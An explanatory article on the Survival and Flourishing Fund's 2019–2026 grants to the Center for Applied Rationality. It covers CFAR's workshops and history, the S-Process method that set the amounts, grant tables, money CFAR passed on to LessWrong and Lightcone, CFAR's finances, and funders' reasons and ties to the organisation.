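# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to the Center for Applied Rationality

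## What is the Center for Applied Rationality, and what did it run?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, taught techniques for thinking and deciding. Between 2019 and 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises a few wealthy donors on grants, recommended about $2.2 million in general support for CFAR. Most of the money came from the programmer Jaan Tallinn. People argue over the grants because SFF published the amounts but not its reasons, and because those who know CFAR well disagree about how much good its workshops did.

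Tallinn, an Estonian engineer who helped build Skype, has since spent much of his fortune on existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, and especially on the risk from artificial intelligence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on such risks and got its money from Tallinn. SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund": it collects applications, gives them to a changing group of independent assessors and passes their recommendations to the donors. The assessors use a method called the S-Process, which turns their numerical judgements into grant amounts. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had co-founded CFAR, set up SFF with Tallinn's support, co-founded BERI and helped devise the S-Process. His roles at both organisations do not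 by themselves show that he was involved in any grant to CFAR.

### From minicamps to AI risk

CFAR grew out of a problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about those dangers and often dismissed them. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to address this, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. A week-long "minicamp" and a longer boot camp took place that summer, and three more minicamps followed in 2012. CFAR was incorporated in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation. It became the Center for Applied Rationality a year later, and it counts its history from 2012.

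EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* names Salamon, Critch, Julia Galef and Valentine Smith as the four founders. Galef was president until 2016, when Salamon took over. CFAR's *Applied Rationality Workshops* describes some of them as "extreme fans" of Yudkowsky's Sequences, a long series of online essays about how reasoning goes wrong, and of his Harry Potter novel on the same theme. They wanted to turn the pursuit of the essays' two goals, true beliefs and success in one's aims, into a daily habit.

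On 3 December 2016 CFAR announced a narrower purpose. Salamon (2016), in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, wrote that the staff now aimed to improve how people think, alone and together, "among the relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk". In their view AI safety had less need of further people who endorsed it than of better collective thinking among those who worked on it. She listed the people CFAR had in mind:

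- students, researchers and project managers in AI and machine learning;
- students and others in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good with money and careers;
- "rationality geeks" who wanted to learn how thinking works in a field as confusing as AI safety.

Some readers disliked the change. One, who had enjoyed a workshop that May, said they had gone partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI. Another worried that attendees would feel pressured to accept that AI safety was important, when they should think it through for themselves. CFAR promised in reply to keep running the public workshops, partly because an independent community of rationalists was valuable and partly because it still needed the fees.

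By Salamon's account, the 2016 post made public a purpose that had shaped CFAR for years. The first minicamp, in 2011, had "Existential Risk" in its title, and CFAR ran a summer programme for MIRI in 2015. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) wrote that in those years she was "scared about AI risk, all the time" and judged workshop guests largely by whether they might do good work on AI safety, give money, or help to organise and spread the community.

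### Inside a mainline workshop

CFAR's standard event, the mainline workshop, is a residential retreat of about four and a half days. About 25 guests share a large house with a dozen or so staff and volunteers. Guests usually share bedrooms as well as meals. CFAR's timetable has an opening session on Wednesday evening, followed by four full days. Breakfast starts at eight, scheduled activities run until nine or half past nine at night, and many guests then talk into the small hours. The staff split guests into groups of about eight for most classes. Guests also get a 200-page handbook and four coaching calls afterwards.

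Staff first interview applicants, usually for ten to fifteen minutes, to judge whether the workshop would suit them. The median participant is 25, the youngest 18 and the oldest over 70. Most workshops have taken place in the San Francisco Bay Area, and others in Austin, Boston, Melbourne, New York, Oxford and Prague.

A CFAR workshop cost $3,900 from 2012 to 2020. The price now ranges from $1,900 to $4,900 depending on income, with financial aid for some participants and a refund for anyone who is dissatisfied. CFAR says the fee pays for the workshop and about half of the organisation's running costs, while donations and grants pay for the rest. General support grants, like those SFF recommended, help pay for that other half.

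Rice and Naik count seven main CFAR workshops in 2013, nine in 2014, four in 2015 and eight in 2017. CFAR reports a total of about sixty from 2012 to early 2020, and counts 1,317 workshop alumni. Salamon gives a larger figure, about 1,900 guests, because she includes everyone who attended any programme of four and a half days or more.

The classes teach named techniques, several of which the staff adapted from psychology. Three of them give the flavour.

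**Trigger-action plans**, or TAPs, closely resemble what psychologists call implementation intentions. A person chooses a specific event as the trigger for a specific action. For example, someone who wants to exercise more might plan, "When I hang up my coat after work, I will put on my running shoes." Hanging up the coat reminds them to start, whereas "I will exercise more" doesn't specify when to begin. The trigger has to be something the person will notice without trying, and the action has to be small enough to do at once.

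**The inner simulator** is CFAR's name for the part of the mind that predicts what will happen next without conscious reasoning. The technique is to ask it questions. Suppose someone plans to finish a report by Friday. She pictures Friday evening with the report unfinished and notices whether this surprises her. If it does not, part of her already expects the plan to fail, and she can imagine what went wrong. Perhaps a colleague never sent the figures. She then asks for the figures today and repeats the test. CFAR calls this repeated use "Murphyjitsu" and traces it to the "prehindsight" that many business leaders recommend.

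**Double crux** is a method for two people who disagree. Each looks for a belief that would change their opinion if they changed their mind about it, and then they look for one that would do this for both of them. For example, two neighbours might disagree about closing the high street to cars because one thinks the shops would lose trade and the other thinks they would gain it. If each would switch sides on learning otherwise, the effect on trade is their double crux, and they can look up what happened in towns that tried it. Often there is no double crux, or the disagreement rests on several beliefs at once, and the method is then less useful.

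In other classes, guests list the nagging problems in their lives ("bugs"), examine the goals behind a habit to see whether something else would meet them better, or try to solve a problem before a five-minute timer runs out. Staff also drew on their own problems. A class called Aversion Factoring came from a close study of how Critch had dealt with a motivation problem. CFAR developed its classes by trial and revision. Staff watched how guests responded to a class and asked them about it weeks or months later.

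### Programmes for researchers and students

Besides its mainline workshops, CFAR ran events for narrower groups, and these had the clearest link to AI risk. The MIRI Summer Fellows programme ran from 7 to 26 July 2015. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that was then CFAR's other main institutional backer, understood that the programme had been fairly successful at finding staff for MIRI. In the same month the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with existential risk, recommended $111,757 for a CFAR workshop for 45 promising AI students. Rice and Naik could not establish whether this workshop was the Summer Fellows programme. In November 2017 CFAR held a workshop for MIRI's own researchers.

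A more regular series began in February 2018, when CFAR and MIRI held the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshop. Seven more followed that year and many more in 2019. According to MIRI, some of the content loosely resembled CFAR's classes, and the rest dealt with AI risk, including forecasting, competing views of where the technical problems lie, and possible lines of research. Recruiting was a background purpose of CFAR's mainline workshops, but it was the stated subject of these.

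CFAR also taught teenagers. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a free camp for mathematically talented high-school students, first met at the University of California, Berkeley, from 6 to 13 August 2012 and then every summer up to 2019, usually for close to two weeks. Critch co-founded SPARC as well. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* describes its European counterpart, the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), as a two-week workshop for about 40 students aged 16 to 19. In May 2019 CFAR announced that it was handing ESPR to a separate organisation under Jan Kulveit. CFAR stopped running programmes for minors after allegations of abuse against a man it had let assist at ESPR. Open Philanthropy nevertheless lists CFAR as the recipient of $700,000 for SPARC in 2022. Grants to CFAR therefore did not always pay for its own workshops, so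 combined totals can mislead.

### The halt of 2020 and the Czech workshops

The classic series ended in early 2020. The pandemic made residential retreats impossible. In June Adam Scholl, an instructor, wrote that the staff were on sabbatical, reading and considering whether to offer online workshops, mentoring or help for other organisations. By September CFAR was trying out a coaching programme.

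The pandemic does not explain why the break lasted so long. Salamon's *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) mentions "something of an existential crisis" in 2020. She had come to think that some ways of getting many people to support the same ideas were bound to be useless, and that she had relied too much on them in her work at CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI. On its home page, CFAR says it "declared narrative bankruptcy" at that time. SFF's two 2019 grants came to $260,000 of the $2.2 million total, so it recommended most of the money from 2020 onwards, when CFAR was mostly not running the workshops it was known for.

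CFAR was still operating in 2022, when a staff member responded in *What is going on with CFAR* to a question about whether it still existed by saying that it "is not defunct". The staff member was then testing material with colleagues at a small workshop. The core staff had shrunk to four people, all working part-time and by the hour, with some occasional instructors.

That autumn some of these people went back to teaching guests. They announced four free workshops in a village about ninety minutes from Prague, between 29 September and 21 November 2022, the last subject to confirmation. The organisers called the series experimental and said they wanted everyone there to build something together instead of buying a product. They dropped the emphasis on "bugs" and asked guests what they wanted and how they might move towards it.

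The Czech series seems to conflict with Salamon's statement, in the 2025 announcement, that CFAR was emerging from "about five years of hibernation". CFAR has since described its November 2025 workshop as its first mainline one "since 2022", which agrees with the Czech dates. The most likely explanation is that CFAR as a whole did not run the series. One of its leaders described it as a project of instructors who developed material for CFAR, together with a couple of the core staff, and said they could not speak for CFAR as a whole. Salamon dates "historical CFAR" from 2012 to 2020. Her five years fit the gap in the organisation's regular programme, but some workshops did take place during that time.

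### The restart

In June 2025 CFAR ran a cheap experimental mini-workshop, at $750, inside a larger summer camp called Arbor. The full restart followed on 5–9 November in California, despite a public objection from Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director. Salamon asked people to start saying "*a* Center for Applied Rationality" because the staff no longer wanted to look like the only authority on the subject.

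About two-thirds of the teaching was classic material. The rest was new and meant to help participants shape their own habits and defer less to the instructors. On the last day, participants spent three and a half hours on an exercise called Questing, in which one person works on any problem they choose for ten minutes while a partner helps as directed, and then the two swap. Participants rated it higher than any other activity in the exit survey. Full-time staff did most of the teaching before 2020, but all the instructors are now very part-time.

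The bigger change is in the workshops' purpose. Salamon wrote in late 2025 that CFAR no longer starts from AI risk when planning its work and does not set out to recruit people to AI safety. She expected CFAR to lose funding as a result, because most of its past donors had given out of concern about AI risk, and she acknowledged that it did not yet have a proven way to support itself. She would close CFAR rather than return to the old approach if the new one could not sustain itself. SFF recommended $5,000 for CFAR in its 2026 round.

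The second pilot workshop was scheduled for 21–25 January 2026 near Austin, Texas. It went ahead, and in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* a guest thanks the people of Austin for their hospitality and the organisers for coping with a storm. In June, Davis Kingsley and pregreene announced another workshop in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, to be held in the Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October. No report of it has appeared, but it probably took place, because the same two organisers mentioned "other workshops we've been running recently" in a 3 December 2026 notice, also titled *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*. That notice invites applications for the next workshop, on 23–27 March 2027.

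## How were the grants decided, and how much did CFAR receive?

SFF recommended money for CFAR's own work in five grant rounds between 2019 and 2022. The amounts came from a simulation, not a committee vote. In the simulation, each assessor, called a Recommender, allocated part of the donors' money as they thought best. The donors, called Funders, made the final decisions.

### How the S-Process works

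S-Process is short for "Simulation Process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) covers a round with six Recommenders and two Funders, Tallinn and SFF itself. The later rounds that funded CFAR also had six Recommenders, and the steps were much the same:

1. Each Recommender reads applications and gives each one a marginal value function, which states how valuable each further dollar to that applicant would be. In 2021 a Recommender did this with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them.
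2. The Recommenders discuss the applications, especially where they disagree, and revise their functions.
3. Each Funder draws up similar functions for the Recommenders, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct a further dollar.
4. The software, a spreadsheet at first and later an app, hands out the money in steps of $1,000. The next $1,000 goes to the Recommender the Funder currently values most, who passes it to the applicant that he or she currently values most. The software then recalculates the values and repeats the step.
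5. The Funders look at the results and may adjust the final amounts.

An invented example shows how much an applicant can receive when only one Recommender supports it. A Funder has $90,000 for two applicants, a workshop charity and a research lab. The Funder equally trusts three Recommenders, Ana, Ben and Chloe, so they take turns and each directs $30,000. Ana values the charity's first dollar at 10 and the lab's at 5, with both values falling steadily to zero at $60,000. Ben and Chloe think the workshops are worthless, and they value the lab's first dollar at 10, falling to zero at $120,000.

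On each turn, Ana compares the value of the next dollar for the charity with that of the next dollar for the lab, and the charity always comes out ahead. By the time she has given the charity all of her $30,000, the value she places on its next dollar has dropped from 10 to 5, but the lab's has dropped to zero because Ben and Chloe have already given the lab $60,000. The charity therefore receives $30,000, although it would have lost a vote by two to one. If the Funder had trusted Ana to direct only $10,000, the charity would have received $10,000.

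SFF designed the process to favour projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and it warned readers not to take the results as the group's average opinion. A large grant to CFAR could therefore mean that one trusted Recommender was very keen, that several were fairly keen, or that a Funder raised the amount at the end, and readers can't tell which from the published figure. Averages gained some influence only later. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) attributes $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended to a simulated Recommender that averages everyone's functions.

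In the earlier rounds, each Recommender could also veto the group's public endorsement of a grant. The Funder could still make a vetoed grant, but SFF would leave it off the round's list. CFAR is on the lists for 2019-Q4, 2020-H2 and 2021-H1, so no Recommender in those rounds vetoed its endorsement. This doesn't show that every Recommender approved of the grants, since someone who thought CFAR a poor use of money might still not have wanted to block the endorsement.

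The veto was no longer in place when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). A year later, SFF's practice was to mark with an asterisk any grant that a Recommender wanted to disown publicly. Its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) include $450,000 for CFAR, and none of the grants listed has an asterisk.

### The grants for CFAR's own work

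The money came from Tallinn, from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and from SFF's donor-advised fund (DAF), a charitable account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation from which SFF recommends grants. The table combines SFF's full list of grants with its announcements for single rounds. Q stands for a quarter of the year and H for a half. Every grant was for general support, which CFAR could spend on any of its charitable work.

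| Round | SFF's DAF | Jaan Tallinn | Jed McCaleb | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019-Q3 | $110,000 | – | – | $110,000 |
| 2019-Q4 | $150,000 | $50,000 | – | $200,000 |
| 2020-H2 | $212,000 | $19,000 | $23,000 | $254,000 |
| 2021-H1 | – | $1,207,000 | – | $1,207,000 |
| 2022-H2 | – | $450,000 | – | $450,000 |
| **Total** | **$472,000** | **$1,726,000** | **$23,000** | **$2,221,000** |

Tallinn is listed as the funder of 78% of the total. Much of the DAF's money was probably his too, because SFF's starting money originally came from him. Only McCaleb's $23,000 clearly came from someone else.

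About three quarters of the money came after 2020, when CFAR had stopped its regular workshops. More than half came in a single grant of $1,207,000, the largest amount listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) and about an eighth of the $9.8 million recommended in that round. CFAR's $450,000 grant in 2022 was the seventh largest in its round and made up less than 5% of that round's money.

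Funders using the same Recommenders could reach very different amounts. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), the DAF gave CFAR $212,000, about a third of its total for the round, while Tallinn gave $19,000, less than 1% of his. Perhaps he and SFF trusted different Recommenders, or one of the two funders changed the amount at the end. Or the DAF's money may have already met most of the need the Recommenders saw at CFAR, making further dollars seem less valuable. Tallinn's small grant in 2020 is therefore poor evidence that he thought little of CFAR, and about six months later he gave it more than sixty times as much.

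CFAR never received a large share of SFF's giving. SFF gave about $43 million from 2019 to 2022, according to a copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki, a reference site. CFAR's direct grants come to roughly 5% of that.

All these figures are SFF's recommendations. SFF warned in its announcements that some grants might not happen if the Funders found them too difficult or slow to complete. CFAR's *Official Records* lists both the DAF and Tallinn among its recent grantors, which confirms that each gave money but not how much. The same page lists CFAR's tax filings for 2012 to 2022, a period that includes every round in the table, but the figures here do not come from those filings. The filings would provide only a rough check, because a charity's total income can include money for other projects it sponsors.

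### Why other totals differ

The CFAR entries on SFF's combined list add up to $2,171,000, which is $50,000 too low. The list omits all of Tallinn's grants from the round in the last quarter of 2019, including one to CFAR that appears in the announcement for that round. CFAR's 2019 grants therefore total $310,000, but the combined list shows only $260,000.

The EA Forum's page on CFAR gives a lower figure, "over $1.6 million". This probably covers the rounds from 2019-Q4 to 2021-H1, which total $1,611,000 on the combined list, or $1,661,000 with Tallinn's missing grant. It leaves out the $110,000 from 2019-Q3, which would have brought either total above $1.7 million, and the $450,000 from late 2022.

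### Money that passed through CFAR

Counting every grant that SFF sent to CFAR as a grant for CFAR's work causes a much larger error. SFF's list has one column for the organisation SFF wants to support and another for the charity that receives the money. The two can differ because a project without charitable status can take donations through an existing charity. CFAR was the receiving charity for LessWrong, the online forum where much of the rationality community writes, and then for Lightcone Infrastructure, which grew out of LessWrong.

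Between 2019 and 2022, these sponsored grants came to $3,790,000:

| Round | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| 2019-Q3 | LessWrong | $260,000 |
| 2020-H1 | LessWrong | $430,000 |
| 2021-H1 | LessWrong | $1,055,000 |
| 2021-H2 | Lightcone Infrastructure | $880,000 |
| 2022-H2 | Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,000,000 |
| 2022-H2 | Rationality Meetups | $140,000 |
| 2022-H2 | Elizabeth Van Nostrand, hosted by Lightcone | $25,000 |

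Most of this money also came from Tallinn, though the largest single contribution to Lightcone in 2021-H2 was $500,000 from the Casey and Family Foundation.

The sponsored and direct grants add up to about $6 million, nearly three times what CFAR received for its own work. CFAR was the receiving charity for $430,000 in 2020-H1 and $880,000 in 2021-H2, although SFF recommended nothing for CFAR itself in either round.

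Counting grants by receiving charity becomes more misleading after 2022, because it makes SFF's support for CFAR seem to grow just as its direct grants stopped. SFF's list shows about $4.3 million going to CFAR as the receiving charity in 2023 and 2024, but none of it was for CFAR's own programmes, and $3.86 million was for Lightcone's general support. The true total may be $100,000 lower, because one grant appears twice with identical details. Lightcone later became a charity in its own right and received its grant directly in the main 2024 round.

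### No listed grants from 2023 to 2025

SFF's lists show no direct grants to CFAR for 2023, 2024 or 2025. But in an appeal on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations, CFAR reported receiving $150,000 from SFF in the second quarter of 2025 and $166,000 from a private donor in the third.

The $150,000 was probably a Speculation Grant, SFF's form of fast funding. About 40 people, called Speculators, have budgets to make these grants outside the S-Process, according to SFF's explanation as copied by Longterm Wiki. An applicant needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration in the main round. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022), applicants could request up to $200,000 from each Speculator who approved, with the first money available as early as a week after the request.

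This would explain both the date of CFAR's grant and its absence from the list. SFF pays Speculation Grants before a round ends, and its 2025 list covers only organisations that went on to receive a final recommendation. Seven organisations on the list account for all of the $590,000 that SFF reported paying in Speculation Grants beyond its final recommendations, so that sum cannot include CFAR's $150,000. SFF evidently left out Speculation Grants to applicants that received no final recommendation, and CFAR may have been one of those applicants. CFAR did not specify what kind of grant it received.

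### CFAR's finances in December 2025

By the end of 2025, CFAR was short of money. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon reported that it had about $129,000, enough for about four months. That implies spending of about $32,000 a month. At that rate, the 2021 grant would have lasted about three years, though CFAR may have spent much faster or slower in 2021.

The largest cost was a house. CFAR owns a venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco, where it holds some of its own events and which it rents to other groups. The venue had lost money since 2020 because CFAR ran fewer programmes there and few outsiders booked it. For 2026 CFAR expected these costs and income:

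| Item | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Venue: mortgage, taxes, upkeep and supplies | –$285,000 |
| Venue: bookings by other groups | +$200,000 |
| About four workshops, after fees | –$130,600 |
| Administration | –$72,000 |
| Developing new classes | –$25,000 |
| **Shortfall** | **–$312,600** |

CFAR estimated the venue's real cost at only $20,000 to $50,000, because using it for its own programmes would save money on other premises. The workshop estimate assumed results like those of November 2025, when the restarted workshop lost about $28,400. CFAR said a workshop with 25 guests paying full price would make a profit, but smaller groups and financial aid could lead to a loss.

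After spending the $129,000, CFAR would still need about $184,000 to cover the shortfall. It estimated that it needed about $200,000 in donations, including any money from SFF. Because it expected SFF to give something, it set the appeal's basic target at $125,000 and kept $200,000 as a higher goal. If donations fell short, CFAR could sell the venue, which Salamon did not want to do but thought would pay for a few years at the current level of spending.

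CFAR expected to hear from SFF within about a week and thought the money would probably be a matching pledge, which SFF pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. The final 2025 list includes no matching pledge to CFAR. Salamon later wrote on Manifund that the appeal had fallen short of its goal but the donations had helped pay for further workshops.

### The $5,000 grant of 2026

CFAR returned to SFF's list in 2026 with $5,000 from Tallinn. Only one applicant on the list received less. SFF expected to distribute $63.64 million in connection with its main round that year, more than twice the upper end of its estimate. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had joined Tallinn as a Funder, but none of CFAR's grant came from him.

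In the same round, the fund recommended about $3.7 million, including a matching pledge, for Lightcone, whose grants had once passed through CFAR's accounts. CFAR's $5,000 would cover less than a fifth of what it lost on the November 2025 workshop.

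## Why did the funders support CFAR?

SFF listed the purpose of every direct grant to CFAR as "general support", which doesn't explain why the funders supported it. Readers have to infer the reasons from what people wrote elsewhere. Tallinn's statements are the most direct evidence, because most of the money was his, but they are very general. Oliver Habryka, who ran the LessWrong forum, wrote about CFAR in much more detail. He was a Recommender in three of the five rounds that funded it (2019-Q4, 2020-H2 and 2021-H1), but he gave his reasons in 2019 on behalf of a different fund. CFAR's other donors provide less direct evidence.

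### Tallinn's priorities and his growing budget

In 2020, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* announced a page explaining Tallinn's philanthropic policies and a commitment to give a minimum amount each year until 2024. In its call for applications for 2022-H2, as in 2020 and 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) referred applicants to a statement of its largest Funder's priorities. These statements guided the Recommenders, but SFF lets them support applications outside the Funders' priority areas and says they sometimes will.

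After SFF had supported the Longevity Research Institute, a reader asked Tallinn whether he now thought such work less important than existential risk. He replied in *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* that he had always ranked human life extension below "civilisation's life extension". CFAR fitted this broad priority, since its stated purpose from 2016 was to improve the thinking of people working on existential risk. But many other applicants fitted it too, so it does not explain why CFAR received more than any of them in 2021-H1.

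Part of the explanation is that Tallinn had much more to give. His grants came to $4.3 million in 2020 and, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, $22 million in 2021. His minimum for each year was 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether, which came to $14.4 million in 2021. SFF's rounds grew accordingly. Its *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) estimated $2.5 million to $3 million for the round, and its *SFF-2021-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021) estimated $9 million to $10 million.

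CFAR received about 7% of the money SFF listed for 2020-H2. The same share of the next round it entered would have been about $690,000, but it received $1,207,000. The larger size of that round therefore accounts for a little under half of the increase. The rest must have another cause, such as a higher opinion of CFAR, a belief that it needed more money, or a Funder's greater trust in a Recommender who favoured it.

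### Habryka's case for CFAR in April 2019

Habryka was one of the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In the fund's *April 2019* (2019), he recommended $150,000 for CFAR, the largest of 21 grants and about a sixth of the round's $875,150. The managers decided by voting and discussion, and the one most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote it up, so the reasons are Habryka's and not necessarily his colleagues'.

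He thought that CFAR's introductory workshops had done a lot of good in three ways. They had given people in effective altruism and the rationality community shared standards for arguing and weighing evidence. Double crux, for instance, had caught on, and he believed this had improved how ideas spread and which projects got resources. The workshops had also made some participants, many of whom were already working on existential risk, much better at their work. And they had helped people loosely attached to the community form close ties with those working on such risks.

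Habryka considered the shared standards especially important for AI risk. Experiments could hardly test the early arguments for taking it seriously, so judging them required people who could use logic, philosophy and models of technological progress. A sceptic could reply that a community that readily accepts arguments no experiment can test may also accept bad ones. The value of the standards depends on whether they help people tell good arguments from bad ones, and Habryka's own impression was that they did.

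Most of his doubts concerned the future. The founding staff and many other early employees had left, and he expected organisations to get much worse when that happened. He named Galef, Critch and Sabien among those who had gone, although Sabien still taught at some workshops. He also thought Salamon had stepped back from setting CFAR's direction, but after speaking to her he added that he was no longer sure.

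Habryka also worried about the workshops. The remaining staff seemed uninterested in improving the introductory workshops or running more of them, though he considered them one of CFAR's best ways to have a large effect. CFAR was struggling to attract talented people. The original instructors had cared most about finding the truth, and had passed this on in conversation even when the official classes were about personal productivity. Habryka thought the new staff cared less about it. If so, the workshops might lose the benefit he valued most, even if the classes stayed the same.

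Habryka recommended the grant anyway, largely because CFAR needed the money. CFAR had skipped its usual fundraiser in autumn 2018 after making what it considered significant mistakes over a decision by a community dispute panel it had set up. It felt that asking the community for money would be in poor taste before it had investigated and made a public statement. Habryka agreed with that choice, but feared that without a grant CFAR would have to lay off many of its staff or take another irreversible step.

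He was also enthusiastic about the workshops that CFAR ran with MIRI for programmers. He expected MIRI to pay for these workshops in any case, but CFAR still had to exist and supply instructors for them.

In the same round, he praised MIRI more warmly and with fewer reservations than CFAR, but recommended only $50,000 for it because its finances were sound. The size of a grant is therefore a poor measure of how highly he rated the recipient. The same caution applies to SFF's grants, because its Recommenders judged what each additional dollar would achieve.

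### The second recommendation

Habryka meant the April grant to keep CFAR going until the next round, when he hoped to have a firmer view of its future. In August he recommended another $150,000. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists CFAR among applicants that the managers recommended but the Fund did not pay. An unnamed private donor had offered to make the donation before the usual checks were complete, and the managers withdrew their recommendation.

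CFAR's application put recruitment first. It described this as the easiest of its effects for outsiders to see, and probably the most important. According to CFAR, 27% of those at a 2019 conference on beneficial AI in Puerto Rico had attended one of its workshops. It also listed 24 people who had decided to work on AI safety after one of its programmes:

- sixteen at MIRI;
- three on OpenAI's safety team;
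- two at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley;
- one each at DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and Ought, a nonprofit working on AI alignment.

Two thirds of the people on the list had gone to work for the organisation CFAR grew out of. The list alone does not show how many would have taken such jobs anyway, but the Fund received confidential estimates from CFAR of how much CFAR had influenced each decision.

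Habryka still stood by his April reasons, but he had not reached the firmer view he wanted. He found CFAR's long-term plans hard to follow, which he blamed partly on its deliberate refusal to make itself easy to judge from outside. He contrasted it with the Against Malaria Foundation, whose donors can check whether the bednets it buys and distributes in poor countries arrived. Donors to CFAR have to judge the people who run it, because they are backing them to do whatever they come to think best.

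He saw advantages in this. A charity that chases simple measures of success may neglect more useful work, and applicants who know what a funder wants to hear tend to say it. But he thought CFAR had gone too far, because an organisation that outsiders can assess finds out more reliably whether its work has any effect.

In the end he relied on trust. He expected Salamon to make many of the strategic decisions, and he had learned a lot from her. He admired CFAR's intellectual culture, had hopes for the people it was training as instructors, and had made some of his own best decisions at its events. He admitted that this evidence would probably not persuade others. It is also hard to reconcile with his fear in April that Salamon was withdrawing from strategic decisions, although by then he had already begun to doubt that she was.

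Some readers of the second recommendation were unconvinced. One asked why CFAR didn't simply publish its ideas for free, and pointed out that Murphyjitsu was an existing technique, the "pre-mortem", under another name. Habryka answered that CFAR's main job was teaching, not discovering new ideas. He argued that few people learn calculus from a book alone, and said he had often failed to get friends to read about the concepts CFAR taught. Fees had also made CFAR possible in its early years, when donations alone could not have sustained it.

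### What CFAR's other donors valued

Open Philanthropy gave CFAR general support of $1,035,000 in 2016, $1,000,000 in 2018 and $375,000 in 2020. The total, $2.41 million, is slightly more than SFF recommended for CFAR's own work between 2019 and 2022. Open Philanthropy's interest in the MIRI Summer Fellows programme suggests that recruitment mattered to it too.

SFF's largest grant came the year after Open Philanthropy's last general support grant. A Recommender can see more value in giving an additional dollar to an applicant that has lost a major donor, which may help explain why SFF's recommendation rose so sharply in 2021.

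In December 2025, Salamon gave a similar account of donors' motives, writing that most of the donations CFAR received from 2012 to 2020 came from people who were concerned about AI risk and valued its recruiting for MIRI. She was well placed to know, but she wrote this after coming to regret much of that recruiting. Her account also stops before SFF recommended three quarters of its money.

Recruitment explains the early grants better than the later ones. By 2021 CFAR had stopped running the regular workshops where it had found most of its recruits. A Recommender might have expected the workshops to resume or wanted to preserve CFAR as an institution, as Habryka did in 2019. The second motive fits a large unrestricted grant to an organisation between programmes, but no statement from SFF confirms it.

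### Ties between the assessors and CFAR

Two of the people best placed to influence the grants had close ties to CFAR. One was Critch, who co-founded it and was a Recommender in 2019-Q4, one of the rounds in which it received a grant. He also played a large part in distributing Tallinn's money through BERI. When BERI prepared to hand over that work in 2019, it expected him to keep advising Tallinn independently.

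Habryka had a more direct tie to CFAR, because LessWrong was legally part of it. In April 2019 he told readers that this technically made him a CFAR employee. He said that LessWrong hired and raised money separately and that he felt free to criticise CFAR, but he admitted a slight reluctance to speak harshly of individuals because he worked in the same building. He also had a practical interest in CFAR's survival, since LessWrong would have needed another legal home if CFAR had closed.

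The Long-Term Future Fund handled possible conflicts of interest informally at the time. Managers noted their own possible conflicts, or ones they suspected in a colleague, in a shared spreadsheet, and the others considered whether the manager concerned should withdraw from the vote. Any manager could veto a grant. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the Fund's grants, was drafting a stricter policy on managers who recommended grants to their own organisations or closely related ones.

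Ties matter more in the S-Process than they would in a majority vote, because one enthusiastic Recommender can direct a substantial sum alone. The 2021-H1 round raises the question most sharply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named four of its six Recommenders: Habryka, Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace and Adam Marblestone. These were the four largest grants to recipients connected with Habryka or Critch:

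| Recipient | Connection | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| CFAR | Co-founded by Critch; legal home of Habryka's LessWrong | $1,207,000 |
| LessWrong | Run by Habryka | $1,055,000 |
| Critch's work at UC Berkeley | Critch established SFF | $898,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Habryka had been a manager in 2019 | $675,000 |

Together they received about $3.8 million, or 39% of the money recommended in the round. Given that share, an outsider would want to know who supported each applicant, and whether Habryka stood aside when the others assessed LessWrong or CFAR. We cannot tell either from the amounts, which do not prove favouritism.

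CFAR received $450,000 in 2022-H2, even though neither Habryka nor Critch was among the named Recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance and Scott Garrabrant that round. The other three Recommenders stayed anonymous, so Habryka or Critch could still have taken part.

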